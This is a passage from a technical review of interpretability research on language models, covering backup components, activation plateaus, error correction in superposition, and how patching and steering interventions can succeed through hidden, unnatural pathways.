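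Neither paper draws this conclusion, but the toy model in Gong and colleagues' proof is consistent with it. In that model, the backup contributes $(1-q)w$, and the proof requires only two values of $q$: 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent. If $q$ could fall gradually, the backup's contribution would rise linearly from zero to $w$, as it would under a fixed coupling.

The disagreement is therefore about units that have no slope near the intact state and start to respond only after enough of the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and acknowledge that they haven't ruled it out.

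Distinguishing a gate from a fixed coupling requires testing several doses, preferably both above and below the normal dose. The invented numbers below show the contributions expected from the two units already described and from a gate that opens when the dose falls below ¼.

| Dose of the core's signal | +2 | +1 (intact) | +½ | 0 (removed) | −1 (inverted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing counterweight (own +1, γ −3) | −5 | −2 | −0.5 | +1 | +4 |
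| Dormant but coupled unit (own +3, γ −3) | −3 | 0 | +1.5 | +3 | +6 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 |

Deleting a component tests only the +1 and 0 columns, where the dormant unit and the gate are identical. They differ at +½ and at +2, and the +2 test strengthens the signal without damaging anything. Freezing a component after the deletion, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads, doesn't distinguish them, because repair is lost in either case.

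Two existing results resemble this test, and both favour a fixed coupling. The backups responded gradually in Gong and colleagues' experiment, and Patrawala and colleagues saw stronger opposition after doubling a layer's output. But Gong and colleagues measured the size of the heads' output instead of its effect on the answer, and Patrawala and colleagues studied whole layers. Ahmad and colleagues did not test doses above +1.

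Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of statements, which could also hide a gate. If the gate opened at a different dose on each statement, each response would be a sudden step, but the average could still be close to a straight line. A decisive experiment would have to follow single prompts through many small changes in dose. For the backup heads, it would also have to vary the part of the name movers' output that stays the same when the names are swapped.

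## Why small disturbances barely change the output

Ahmad and colleagues found that later components respond gradually when a signal weakens, with no obvious threshold. But when an experimenter leaves every component in place and shifts the whole residual stream away from its original value, the output hardly changes at first, then changes a great deal with a small further shift.

Heimersheim and Mendel ran ten-token snippets of web text through GPT-2 small and rotated the residual stream at the last token after the first layer towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. The researchers call this flat region an activation plateau.

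These disturbances are large, even though they barely change the output. The model tolerates a 40° rotation, which moves an activation by 2 sin 20° ≈ 0.68 of its length. It doesn't tolerate the same rotation when the starting point is an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The plateau therefore can't be due to later layers ignoring this part of the stream altogether.

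### Regions with borders

Janiak and colleagues explored the space between real activations. They recorded the stream after the first layer at the last token of two prompts, which gave two vectors $A$ and $B$. Then they ran the first prompt again with the vector replaced by

$$A + \alpha(B - A),$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step they measured how far the stream after the last layer had moved from its normal state.

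One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, continues the first with "quiet" and the second with "a". As $\alpha$ rose, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to its final value. The difference between the two continuations' logits followed a similar curve. For a pair of prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was almost straight.

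Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions, while similar ones tend to share a region. The claim about similar prompts is less certain because they scaled every curve to end at the same height, so a straight line doesn't show whether the output changed a little or a lot.

They repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated snippets from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and steepened during training. It stopped steepening earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so the regions are learned.

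A steeper average curve could mean that existing borders sharpen or that new regions form. To check, Janiak and colleagues took flat slices through the residual stream and coloured each point by how closely its output resembled the outputs of three real activations. Early in training, the colours blended smoothly. Later, they formed solid patches with narrow borders, and in a few slices one patch seemed to split in two.

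The regions are large enough that the path from one prompt to another usually crossed only one border, even though hundreds or thousands of the gates that control MLP neurons changed sign along the way. Many neurons therefore respond to movement within a region, but their responses have little effect on the output. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

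### How the flatness builds up

*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) examined which parts of the network produce the plateau. They interpolated between pairs of prompts in GPT-2 Large and measured the result after every layer instead of only at the end. No single layer produced the plateau. Each layer flattened the curve near both ends and steepened it in the middle, so the sharpness depended mainly on the number of layers between the interpolation and the measurement. Earlier layers contributed somewhat more than later ones.

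A weak correction in each layer is enough to remove most of a small disturbance. If every layer reduced it by 10%, for example, only about 4% would remain after 30 layers.

To separate the effects of attention and MLP layers, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the outputs of one type at their average over the whole interpolation. Freezing the MLP layers removed the plateaus completely, while freezing attention changed the curves little. Attention wasn't needed for the plateaus in these examples, though it could have produced them in principle, because a head that puts most of its weight on one token still does so when its scores shift slightly.

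A small change in the MLP layers' input changed their output most at the border, so points on either side moved apart, towards the two real activations. The plateaus were almost unchanged in Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, so they don't require normalisation.

Later layers also seem to cancel part of the disturbance itself. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that the trace of an injected vector in the residual stream shrank roughly exponentially over the following layers, and the stream's direction returned towards normal.

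This effect resembles the correction between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues describe. But GPT-2 shows clear plateaus and lacks that correction, so the two effects must be at least partly separate.

### Why a network might have to suppress noise

The most developed explanation of plateaus comes from the theory of superposition. In this theory, a network represents each feature of the text, such as being in French, as a direction in the residual stream. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can all be at right angles to one another. The network can store more features than that only if their directions overlap slightly.

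Suppose each feature has a direction of length 1, and a neuron reads a feature by measuring how far the stream extends in that direction. The reading should be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, but every other active feature adds its overlap with that direction. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. These overlaps can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel, and $k$ active features produce interference of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same order of magnitude.

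With 50 active features in 768 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.26. Suppose the network treated a feature as present whenever its reading exceeded 0.5. If the interference followed a bell curve, about 2.5% of absent features would be wrongly counted as present, or 250 in every 10,000. A trained network could arrange its feature directions to overlap less than random ones do, but some overlap would remain.

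Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied what happens when a network also computes with such features. The network's basic task is to determine, for every pair of features, whether both are present. It can do this by giving each pair its own neuron, which adds the two readings, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. The neuron's output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.

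This takes a very large number of neurons. Hänni and colleagues describe a network that needs fewer, in which each neuron reads a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. The next layer computes whether a particular pair of features is present by averaging all the neurons that read both. Other features sometimes activate a few of these neurons, but if few features are present at once, the averaging keeps the resulting error small.

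The next layer still computes with the error, though, and over many layers the error can grow exponentially. If it started at 0.02 and doubled with each layer, it would pass 0.5 after five layers, and the network could no longer distinguish present features from absent ones.

Hänni and colleagues reduce interference by putting a cleaning layer between consecutive computing layers. They prove that if the interference is small enough to begin with, one MLP layer can output the same features with much less of it. A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can carry out long computations in superposition, but it must be twice as deep.

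A simple cleaning rule would set readings below 0.25 to 0, set readings above 0.75 to 1, and stretch the range in between to cover 0 to 1. Readings of 0.1 and 0.9 then become 0 and 1. Readings of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.3 and 0.7, so the difference between them doubles. The rule creates a plateau around each clean state, 0 and 1, and a steep border between the plateaus.

It also makes the effect of a push depend on its direction. A push of length $L$ along one feature changes that feature's reading by $L$. A push of the same length in a random direction changes each reading by only about $L/\sqrt{d}$, so a random push has to be much longer before any reading crosses the cut-off.

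The proofs apply to networks made only of MLP layers, without a residual stream, and to features that are either on or off, and usually off. Hänni and colleagues accept that real networks may also use features that vary in strength. The true-or-false signal that Ahmad and colleagues studied looks like such a feature, since halving it changed the contributions of later components roughly in proportion.

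Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 only weak evidence of error correction. A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that a model would show such plateaus even without superposition, as long as it represented concepts as directions and behaved correctly. Heimersheim replied that the results still called for some kind of error correction, though not necessarily this kind.

### Earlier attempts to test for features

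The prediction about directions is a better test than the prediction of a plateau because it is more specific. Heimersheim and Mendel had tested it by pushing a real activation towards either another real activation or an artificial one. The difference between two real activations should consist of a few hundred features, while a random direction spreads over many more. Pushes towards real activations changed the output sooner than pushes towards artificial ones.

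Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. To move from a starting activation to a target, the experimenter adds the target and subtracts the start, so the disturbance also removes whatever the original activation contained. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two activations unrelated to the starting point. Over about 2 million tokens, directions built from real activations then had nearly the same effect as those built from artificial ones. Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in its result.

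Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called latents, are often interpretable and are candidates for the model's features. If they are the model's features, combining them should produce an artificial activation that the model processes like a real one.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They replaced the latents in a real activation with others that were similarly common and had similar angles to the strongest latent. As targets, these artificial activations worked well. GPT-2 small's output changed fastest after a push of 21.7 units on average, compared with 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards random ones. (These pushes also subtracted the starting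 activation, so they share the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified.)

When used as starting points, the artificial activations had weaker plateaus than real ones, even though Giglemiani and colleagues had carefully matched the latents. Either a real activation has structure beyond a plausible set of latents, or the latents are not quite the features the network uses.

### Comparing two directions with their mixture

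*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) compares pushes along each of two directions with pushes along mixtures of the two, which avoids the problem of the original activation. A network with feature-specific error correction would suppress noise but let features through. A push along either of two features should then leave the plateau, where the output barely changes, sooner than an equivalent push divided between them.

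Their main candidates are contrastive directions. For gender, they averaged the differences in activations between matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these directions, covering 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. They then formed 318 pairs, leaving out any two directions that overlapped much.

Each test starts with an activation $a$ from ordinary text, early in the network, and rotates it by an angle $\theta$ towards a direction $d$ without changing its length:

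$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\; |a|\; d,$$

where $d$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $a$. The researchers measured how far the stream had moved by the second-to-last layer and took the median over 30 short prompts. They defined the breaking angle as the smallest angle at which this response reached a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response of the less responsive one, which guarantees that both directions reach it.

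They found the breaking angles for each direction alone and for a range of mixtures. For a given mixture, let $x$ be the distance the push has gone along the first direction when the plateau breaks, as a fraction of the distance needed along that direction alone. Let $y$ be the same for the second direction. (They measure these distances by the sine of the angle.) They then looked for the exponent $p$ that best fits

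$$x^p + y^p = 1.$$

If $p$ is 2, the points lie on a circle, and only the overall length of the push matters when the two scales are equal. A larger $p$ makes the curve bulge towards the corners of a square. In the limit of infinite $p$, each direction has its own threshold, and a push along one doesn't bring the other any closer to its threshold.

For the wealth and gender directions in Google's Gemma-2-9B, $p$ was 2.40. The measured points were on average 1.2% away from the fitted curve.

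### How much further a mixture has to go

The exponent is easier to judge as a distance. In an equal mixture $x = y$, so $2x^p = 1$ and $x = 2^{-1/p}$. The total length of the push is $\sqrt{2}$ times this, or

$$2^{1/2 - 1/p},$$

compared with 1 for either direction alone. At $p = 2$ the mixture has to go exactly as far as a single direction. At the mean for contrastive directions, 2.42, it has to go about 6% further, and at the limit 41% further. If both directions broke the plateau at 30° on their own, the mixture would break it at about 32° for $p = 2.42$ and at 45° for the limit.

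The last column of this table applies the formula to the mean exponents from Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Extra distance for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
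| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers, so the directions it finds should be sensitive. The exponent measures whether they are more sensitive than mixtures of them. The evidence that they are is thin, because the exponent's interval almost reaches 2. The principal components are the directions in which ordinary activations vary most. The random differences come from the same averaging as the contrastive directions, but with texts paired at random.

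The two random controls are less informative than they look. An equal mixture of two random directions is also a random direction, so $p$ should be near 2 whatever the network does. The same is roughly true of the random differences. These controls show only that the method doesn't produce high exponents by itself. The principal components could have given a different exponent, but their interval is the widest of the three.

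A better check was to rotate contrastive directions gradually towards random ones, which lowered the exponent steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. Across these models and different layers, measures, thresholds and kinds of text, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

The main results come from a Gemma model, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as the exception to their finding of stable regions. The exponent test works without a flat plateau because it requires only an angle at which the response reaches half its maximum, and a curve that rises smoothly from the start also has one.

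### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

When $p$ is 2, the response to a push depends on a weighted sum of squares. Take two features at right angles, with sensitivities $w_1$ and $w_2$. A mixture in the proportions $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ has sensitivity

$$w_1\cos^2\varphi + w_2\sin^2\varphi,$$

which is a weighted average of the two. Every mixture is therefore at least as sensitive as the weaker feature, so the network can't respond more to both features than to all their mixtures. With an exponent of 4 and equal sensitivities, an equal mixture scores only half as much as either feature. Superposition makes the problem worse, because a sum of squares has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the stream has dimensions, while the theory requires more features than that.

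The measured exponents may be too low, because contrastive directions only approximate whatever features the model uses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this on a small artificial network that removes noise from its input. It had 1,024 neurons and between 4 and 16 times as many features, all known exactly. Along the true features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, so an equal mixture of two features had to go 12–15% further than a single feature to leave the plateau. In one example, the plateau ended at distances of 4.1 to 4.3 along two single features, 4.70 along their mixture and 5.93 along random directions.

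When the researchers tilted the directions until their cosine similarity with the true features was about 0.8, the exponent dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for language models. This makes it plausible that a language model's true features have higher exponents, but it can't show how high. The artificial network has two layers and an unusual activation function, and its designers fixed most of its weights at random instead of training them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't rely much on the exact exponents measured in it.

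### What a high exponent leaves open

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features without labelled examples by searching for the directions with the highest exponents. In their preliminary results, the search also found directions that don't otherwise behave like features, so an exponent $p$ above 2 seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

An exponent above 2 also doesn't prove that a network computes in superposition. The theory requires this result, but other theories allow it too. A network with fewer features than dimensions could still apply a separate threshold to each feature, which would also give an exponent above 2. The 33 contrastive directions could easily all be at right angles to each other in a stream with thousands of dimensions.

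Alternatively, the network may pull a disturbed state back towards the kinds of state that real text produces, without treating individual features separately. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found signs of such a pull in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models. They drew a circle through two activations, passed the points on it through several layers, and measured how quickly the output changed along the circle. The output changed slowly around natural activations and quickly in a stretch between two of them. They call the slow zones basins and the fast stretch a barrier.

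Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones also lay in a slow zone, but two of them usually shared the same zone, with no barrier between them. Heimersheim and Mendel, by contrast, found no plateau around artificial activations in GPT-2 small. The results may differ because Finlayson and colleagues often measured the effect of only four layers, while Heimersheim and Mendel used almost the whole network.

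The artificial activations also became more natural as they passed through the network. Natural activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, but the artificial ones shrank at many layers. To shrink an activation, a layer has to add a vector that points partly in the opposite direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. After more layers, the artificial activations' growth approached the natural rate.

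A general pull of this kind could explain plateaus, but it wouldn't by itself explain why a contrastive direction has more effect than a mixture of two. Both mechanisms may contribute.

### From no effect to a large one

If the output responds weakly up to a border and strongly beyond it, the strength of an intervention matters as much as its direction. Doubling the strength may far more than double the effect. An experimenter who sees no change and concludes that the direction is irrelevant may have stopped just short of the border.

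*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering accuracy rises sharply over a narrow range of steering strengths. But accuracy is a misleading measure here because it depends only on which option scores highest. It can jump when one option overtakes another, even if that option's score has been rising steadily.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the role of the borders more directly. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding the average difference between activations from the two languages. With the best fixed strength, the model still produced a non-Chinese token 8.2% of the time on text from outside the tuning data. Adjusting the strength for each token so that the activation landed in the neighbouring basin reduced this to 6.6%. The improvement supports their account, although the best fixed strength had already achieved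 most of the effect. In another Llama model, moving a single token's activation into a basin associated with refusals was enough to make the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

Even small disturbances change some behaviours. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering towards a personality trait had an effect even at low strengths. The effect peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while the coherence of the answers fell throughout. Averaging over prompts may again be obscuring sudden changes on individual prompts, or such traits may come in degrees.

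Plateaus are a particular problem for gradient-based methods such as attribution patching. These methods estimate the effect of a large change by measuring the effect of a tiny one and extending it in a straight line. On a plateau the gradient is close to zero, so they predict almost no effect even from a replacement that crosses the plateau's border. Plateaus remain when LayerNorm is removed, which might partly explain why removing it did not give Baroni and colleagues more accurate estimates.

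Interventions that have little effect separately can also have a large effect together, so testing them one at a time can miss it. By the formula for mixtures, two pushes along different contrastive directions would jointly break the plateau once each had gone about 75% of the distance it needs alone ($2^{-1/2.42} \approx 0.75$). Adding weak noise to a model's activations to expose hidden behaviour could similarly fail if the noise never takes the model across a border.

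## Interventions that give the expected answer by the wrong route

When a network absorbs a disturbance, through a backup or a plateau, researchers may overlook a part that matters. They can also make the opposite mistake when an inserted signal changes the output exactly as predicted, but does so through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues call such a part a hidden pathway. These cases are easy to miss because researchers have little reason to question an experiment that gave the expected result.

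### Harmless and pernicious departures

In Grant and colleagues' disc example, patching one coordinate moved an activation to $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the region that natural activations fill. Their general proof shows that patching can produce activations outside any convex region except a box aligned with the axes. Suppose every patched activation stayed inside the natural region. An experimenter could then take the first coordinate from one natural activation, the second from another and so on, and the result would always be natural. The region would therefore contain every combination of the coordinate values found in natural activations, and the only convex region that does is a box. A disc has no corners, so some patches must land outside it, although many will not.

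Whether this matters depends on what later layers do with the difference. If the next layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the patch has added a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh,$$

and the departure has no effect. Grant and colleagues call this harmless. A departure can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of some quantity, because its size can then take an unnatural value without changing anything.

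A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway and so undermines a claim about how the model normally works. The label therefore depends on the claim, and someone who only wants to control the output may not mind which route the signal takes.

Grant and colleagues illustrate the pernicious case with a small network that reads four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and has three neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} n_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\ n_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\ n_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

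The network assigns an input to class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates $n_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates $n_2$. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the three neurons. The third neuron is inactive on all four.

An experimenter can turn B into A by adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), a common technique called mean-difference patching. The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A, as intended. But $n_1$ and $n_2$ are still inactive, and the whole score of 0.5 comes from $n_3$, which no natural input activates.

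The second B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and activates $n_1$, which class A does use. This success still depends on $h_4$ being 0.5, and $h_4$ is zero in both A activations. Moving either patched state to the nearest point on the line between the two A activations gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the score is zero, so the network no longer answers A.

A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal to the same network. With the first patched activation, the network answers A when the context signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above. With natural activations, the signal must exceed 1.25 to produce C. A researcher who tested only weak context signals would see nothing wrong with the patch.

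### The dispute over patching a single direction

An earlier argument about hidden pathways concerned a finer kind of patching. Researchers may want to replace only the part of an activation that lies along one feature's direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $p$ and $p'$ are how far the activations from two runs extend along it, the patched activation is

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (p' - p)\,v.$$

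Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a suitable direction $v$. DAS adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as desired.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this search can find a direction $v$ that the model doesn't use. For a patch to work, the activation along $v$ must differ between the two prompts, and changing it must be able to affect the output. These two properties can come from different parts of $v$. A disconnected part varies with the prompt but has no effect on later layers, while a dormant part could affect the output but hardly varies on natural inputs. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the disconnected part to activate the dormant one.

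Their toy example is a network that copies its input. It computes three hidden values from $x$, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. $h_1$ is disconnected from the output, $h_2$ is dormant and $h_3$ carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter patches in values from a run with input 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along an equal mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ leaves $h_3$ at 1 but changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5.

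Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about the repeated name's position. MLP layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. DAS nevertheless found a direction in that layer that appeared to carry the position signal. Patching along this direction from a sentence with the names in the other order cut the correct name's margin by 46.7%.

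Two checks cast doubt on this direction. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that the layer's output weights map to zero, the cut in the margin shrank to 13.5%. When they patched the whole MLP layer, the margin rose by 8%. By contrast, a direction that DAS found in the residual stream cut the margin by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. The cut was still 127.5% when they removed the part that the name movers can't read, and 123.6% when they patched the whole residual stream.

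An MLP layer can have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find misleading directions in any MLP layer that lies between two communicating components, whether or not the layer takes part in the task. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

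They report similar results for facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching along a direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also show that a popular method for editing facts, which makes a small change to an MLP layer's weights, is nearly equivalent to this kind of patch over a range of layers. This would explain an earlier finding that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

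In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They applied Makelov and colleagues' first check to $h_3$, the direction in the toy network that everyone agrees is correct, and found that it would count as an illusion too. Part of $h_3$ lies in a direction that does not affect the output, since lowering $h_2$ by 1 and raising $h_3$ by 2 leaves $2h_2 + h_3$ unchanged. With that part removed, patching 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

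Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. The margin can fall by about half without changing the answer, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each direction may do no more than produce one particular answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about accuracy on the name task. They argue that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts half the margin is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

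Wu and colleagues repeated Makelov and colleagues' name experiment and got similar results. Patching a residual-stream direction changed about 70% of answers, compared with 74.8% in the original, and patching an MLP direction changed 4%, compared with 4.2%. The two groups disagree about what the MLP direction means. It could be part of a real structure that is normally invisible because two signals within the layer cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely.

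Wu and colleagues' calculation shows that the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% can't settle the matter. But the result with random weights is harder to explain as a discovery about the model, because those weights contain nothing learned in training. Neither side could measure how often successful interventions take the wrong route, because nobody knew the right route in enough cases.

### Planting pathways with a known answer

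In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen created interventions that give the expected answer by the wrong route by adding hidden pathways, made of 24 extra units, to each trained model. Each unit reads the input to one MLP layer along a chosen direction and stays at zero unless the reading exceeds the highest value from any benchmark prompt. The altered model therefore makes the same decisions as the original on all those prompts. After an intervention succeeds, Liu and Chen repeat it with the extra units switched off. If the answer flips back, the intervention had succeeded through those units.

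The study used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two main tasks. In the verb task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the gender task, it chooses between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". The study covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions, including some on unaltered models. The interventions include ordinary patching, mean-difference patching at up to five times the normal strength, and several versions of DAS.

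In Liu and Chen's tests, an altered activation's distance from natural ones was a poor indicator that an intervention had succeeded by the wrong route. They looked only at successful interventions, and measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat approximation of the natural region around it. On the gender task, the AUC for picking out wrong-route successes was between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because genuine successes tended to be further from natural activations. On the verb task, neither measure's AUC exceeded 0.62.

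A plausible reason is that some planted units push towards the expected answer, so a small disturbance can change the model's answer, while changing it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. Grant and colleagues had proposed a more elaborate check, which takes the part of the altered activation that lies outside the natural region, adds it to natural activations and tests whether the output changes. In the benchmark, the check's AUC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, depending on the model, task and pathway type.

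This also limits how much Grant and colleagues' proposed remedy can help. They trained DAS with an extra penalty for distance from natural activations that have the intended feature values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a light penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a small synthetic network, alignments trained with the penalty also transferred better to unfamiliar classes. But if interventions that work by the wrong route can land closer to natural activations than those that work by the right one, reducing the distance doesn't guarantee the right route, and Grant and colleagues say themselves that it only lowers the risk.

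### Clamping what comes after

Liu and Chen got much better results by looking at the layers after the intervention. For each later MLP neuron, they recorded the range of activations in natural runs that gave the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.2%. They then repeated the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, one layer after another, and measured how much of the decision disappeared:

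$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{margin lost when neurons are clamped}}{\text{typical margin on natural prompts}}.$$

An intervention should lose much of its margin if its success depends on unnatural activity, but none if its departure from natural activity is harmless, since a harmless departure doesn't change the later neurons at all.

How well the clamping test works depends on what the hidden pathway does to individual neurons. In three of the designs, the pathway either consists of new, normally silent units or pushes one or 64 existing neurons beyond their usual range. For these designs, the test had an AUC between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model and task. The result for the silent units is close to circular, because clamping them to their natural range switches them off, and Liu and Chen also switch them off to decide which successes came by the wrong route.

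In the fourth design, the pathway acts through 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural. Clamping therefore does little, and the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Liu and Chen tried moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones first, which can correct an unusual combination. This raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on the Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but it was 0.48 on Qwen's gender task, no better than guessing. They regard this kind of pathway as an open problem.

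The benchmark also supports Makelov and colleagues' concern about searching for directions. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on gender-task models with one of the three more visible kinds of pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes relied mainly on the pathway. DAS is trained only to change the output, so its training doesn't penalize using the pathway. On the verb task, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen.

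Liu and Chen tested a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers only on GPT-2, where it greatly reduced the problem. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied on the pathway fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate dropped from 94–98% to 87–89%. So the search could find the model's own mechanism when training discouraged the alternative. But when they also barred the search from the directions that carry the genuine signal, it still found some false successes, and 92–100% of these relied on the pathway.

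### What the test finds in unaltered models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often, so Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the original models. They counted a success as suspect if clamping removed more than one typical natural margin. For ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

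The researchers then made wrong routes more likely by preventing DAS from using the direction it normally finds and the directions in which natural activations vary most. If the search still succeeds, the effect must come from other directions. In Pythia-6.9B, when they excluded the usual direction and only the most variable one, the search succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes was suspect. The genuine signal probably extends over more directions than the researchers excluded.

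In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of successes on the verb task were suspect (49 of 154 with one such direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded). On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token after layer 20, and they involved neurons that are normally active but had left their usual range. Full patches and mean-difference patches at the same place produced no suspect cases. The restricted search rarely succeeded in Qwen (about 6% of attempts on the verb task), so the 30% applies to a small number of unusual interventions. The suspect cases are also only candidates, because nobody planted a pathway in this model, so there is no known answer to check against.

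The low figures elsewhere don't rule out hidden pathways either. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it detected 80–94% of wrong-route successes if individual neurons had left their range, but at most 2.6% if each neuron stayed in its range and only the combination was unnatural. A model could have many pathways that rely on such combinations and still pass the test. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and in the two largest models only every second layer, so it would miss a route through attention heads or other positions. Later layers may also compensate for the clamping, which makes the lost margin an imperfect measure of what the decision depended on.

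### When either of two components will do

A patch can mislead even if every part of the network responds normally. The patched component reflects one prompt while the rest of the model reflects another. If later layers do more than add the two, the effect of the patch depends on both. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of a patching score comes from this dependence, which they call an interaction.

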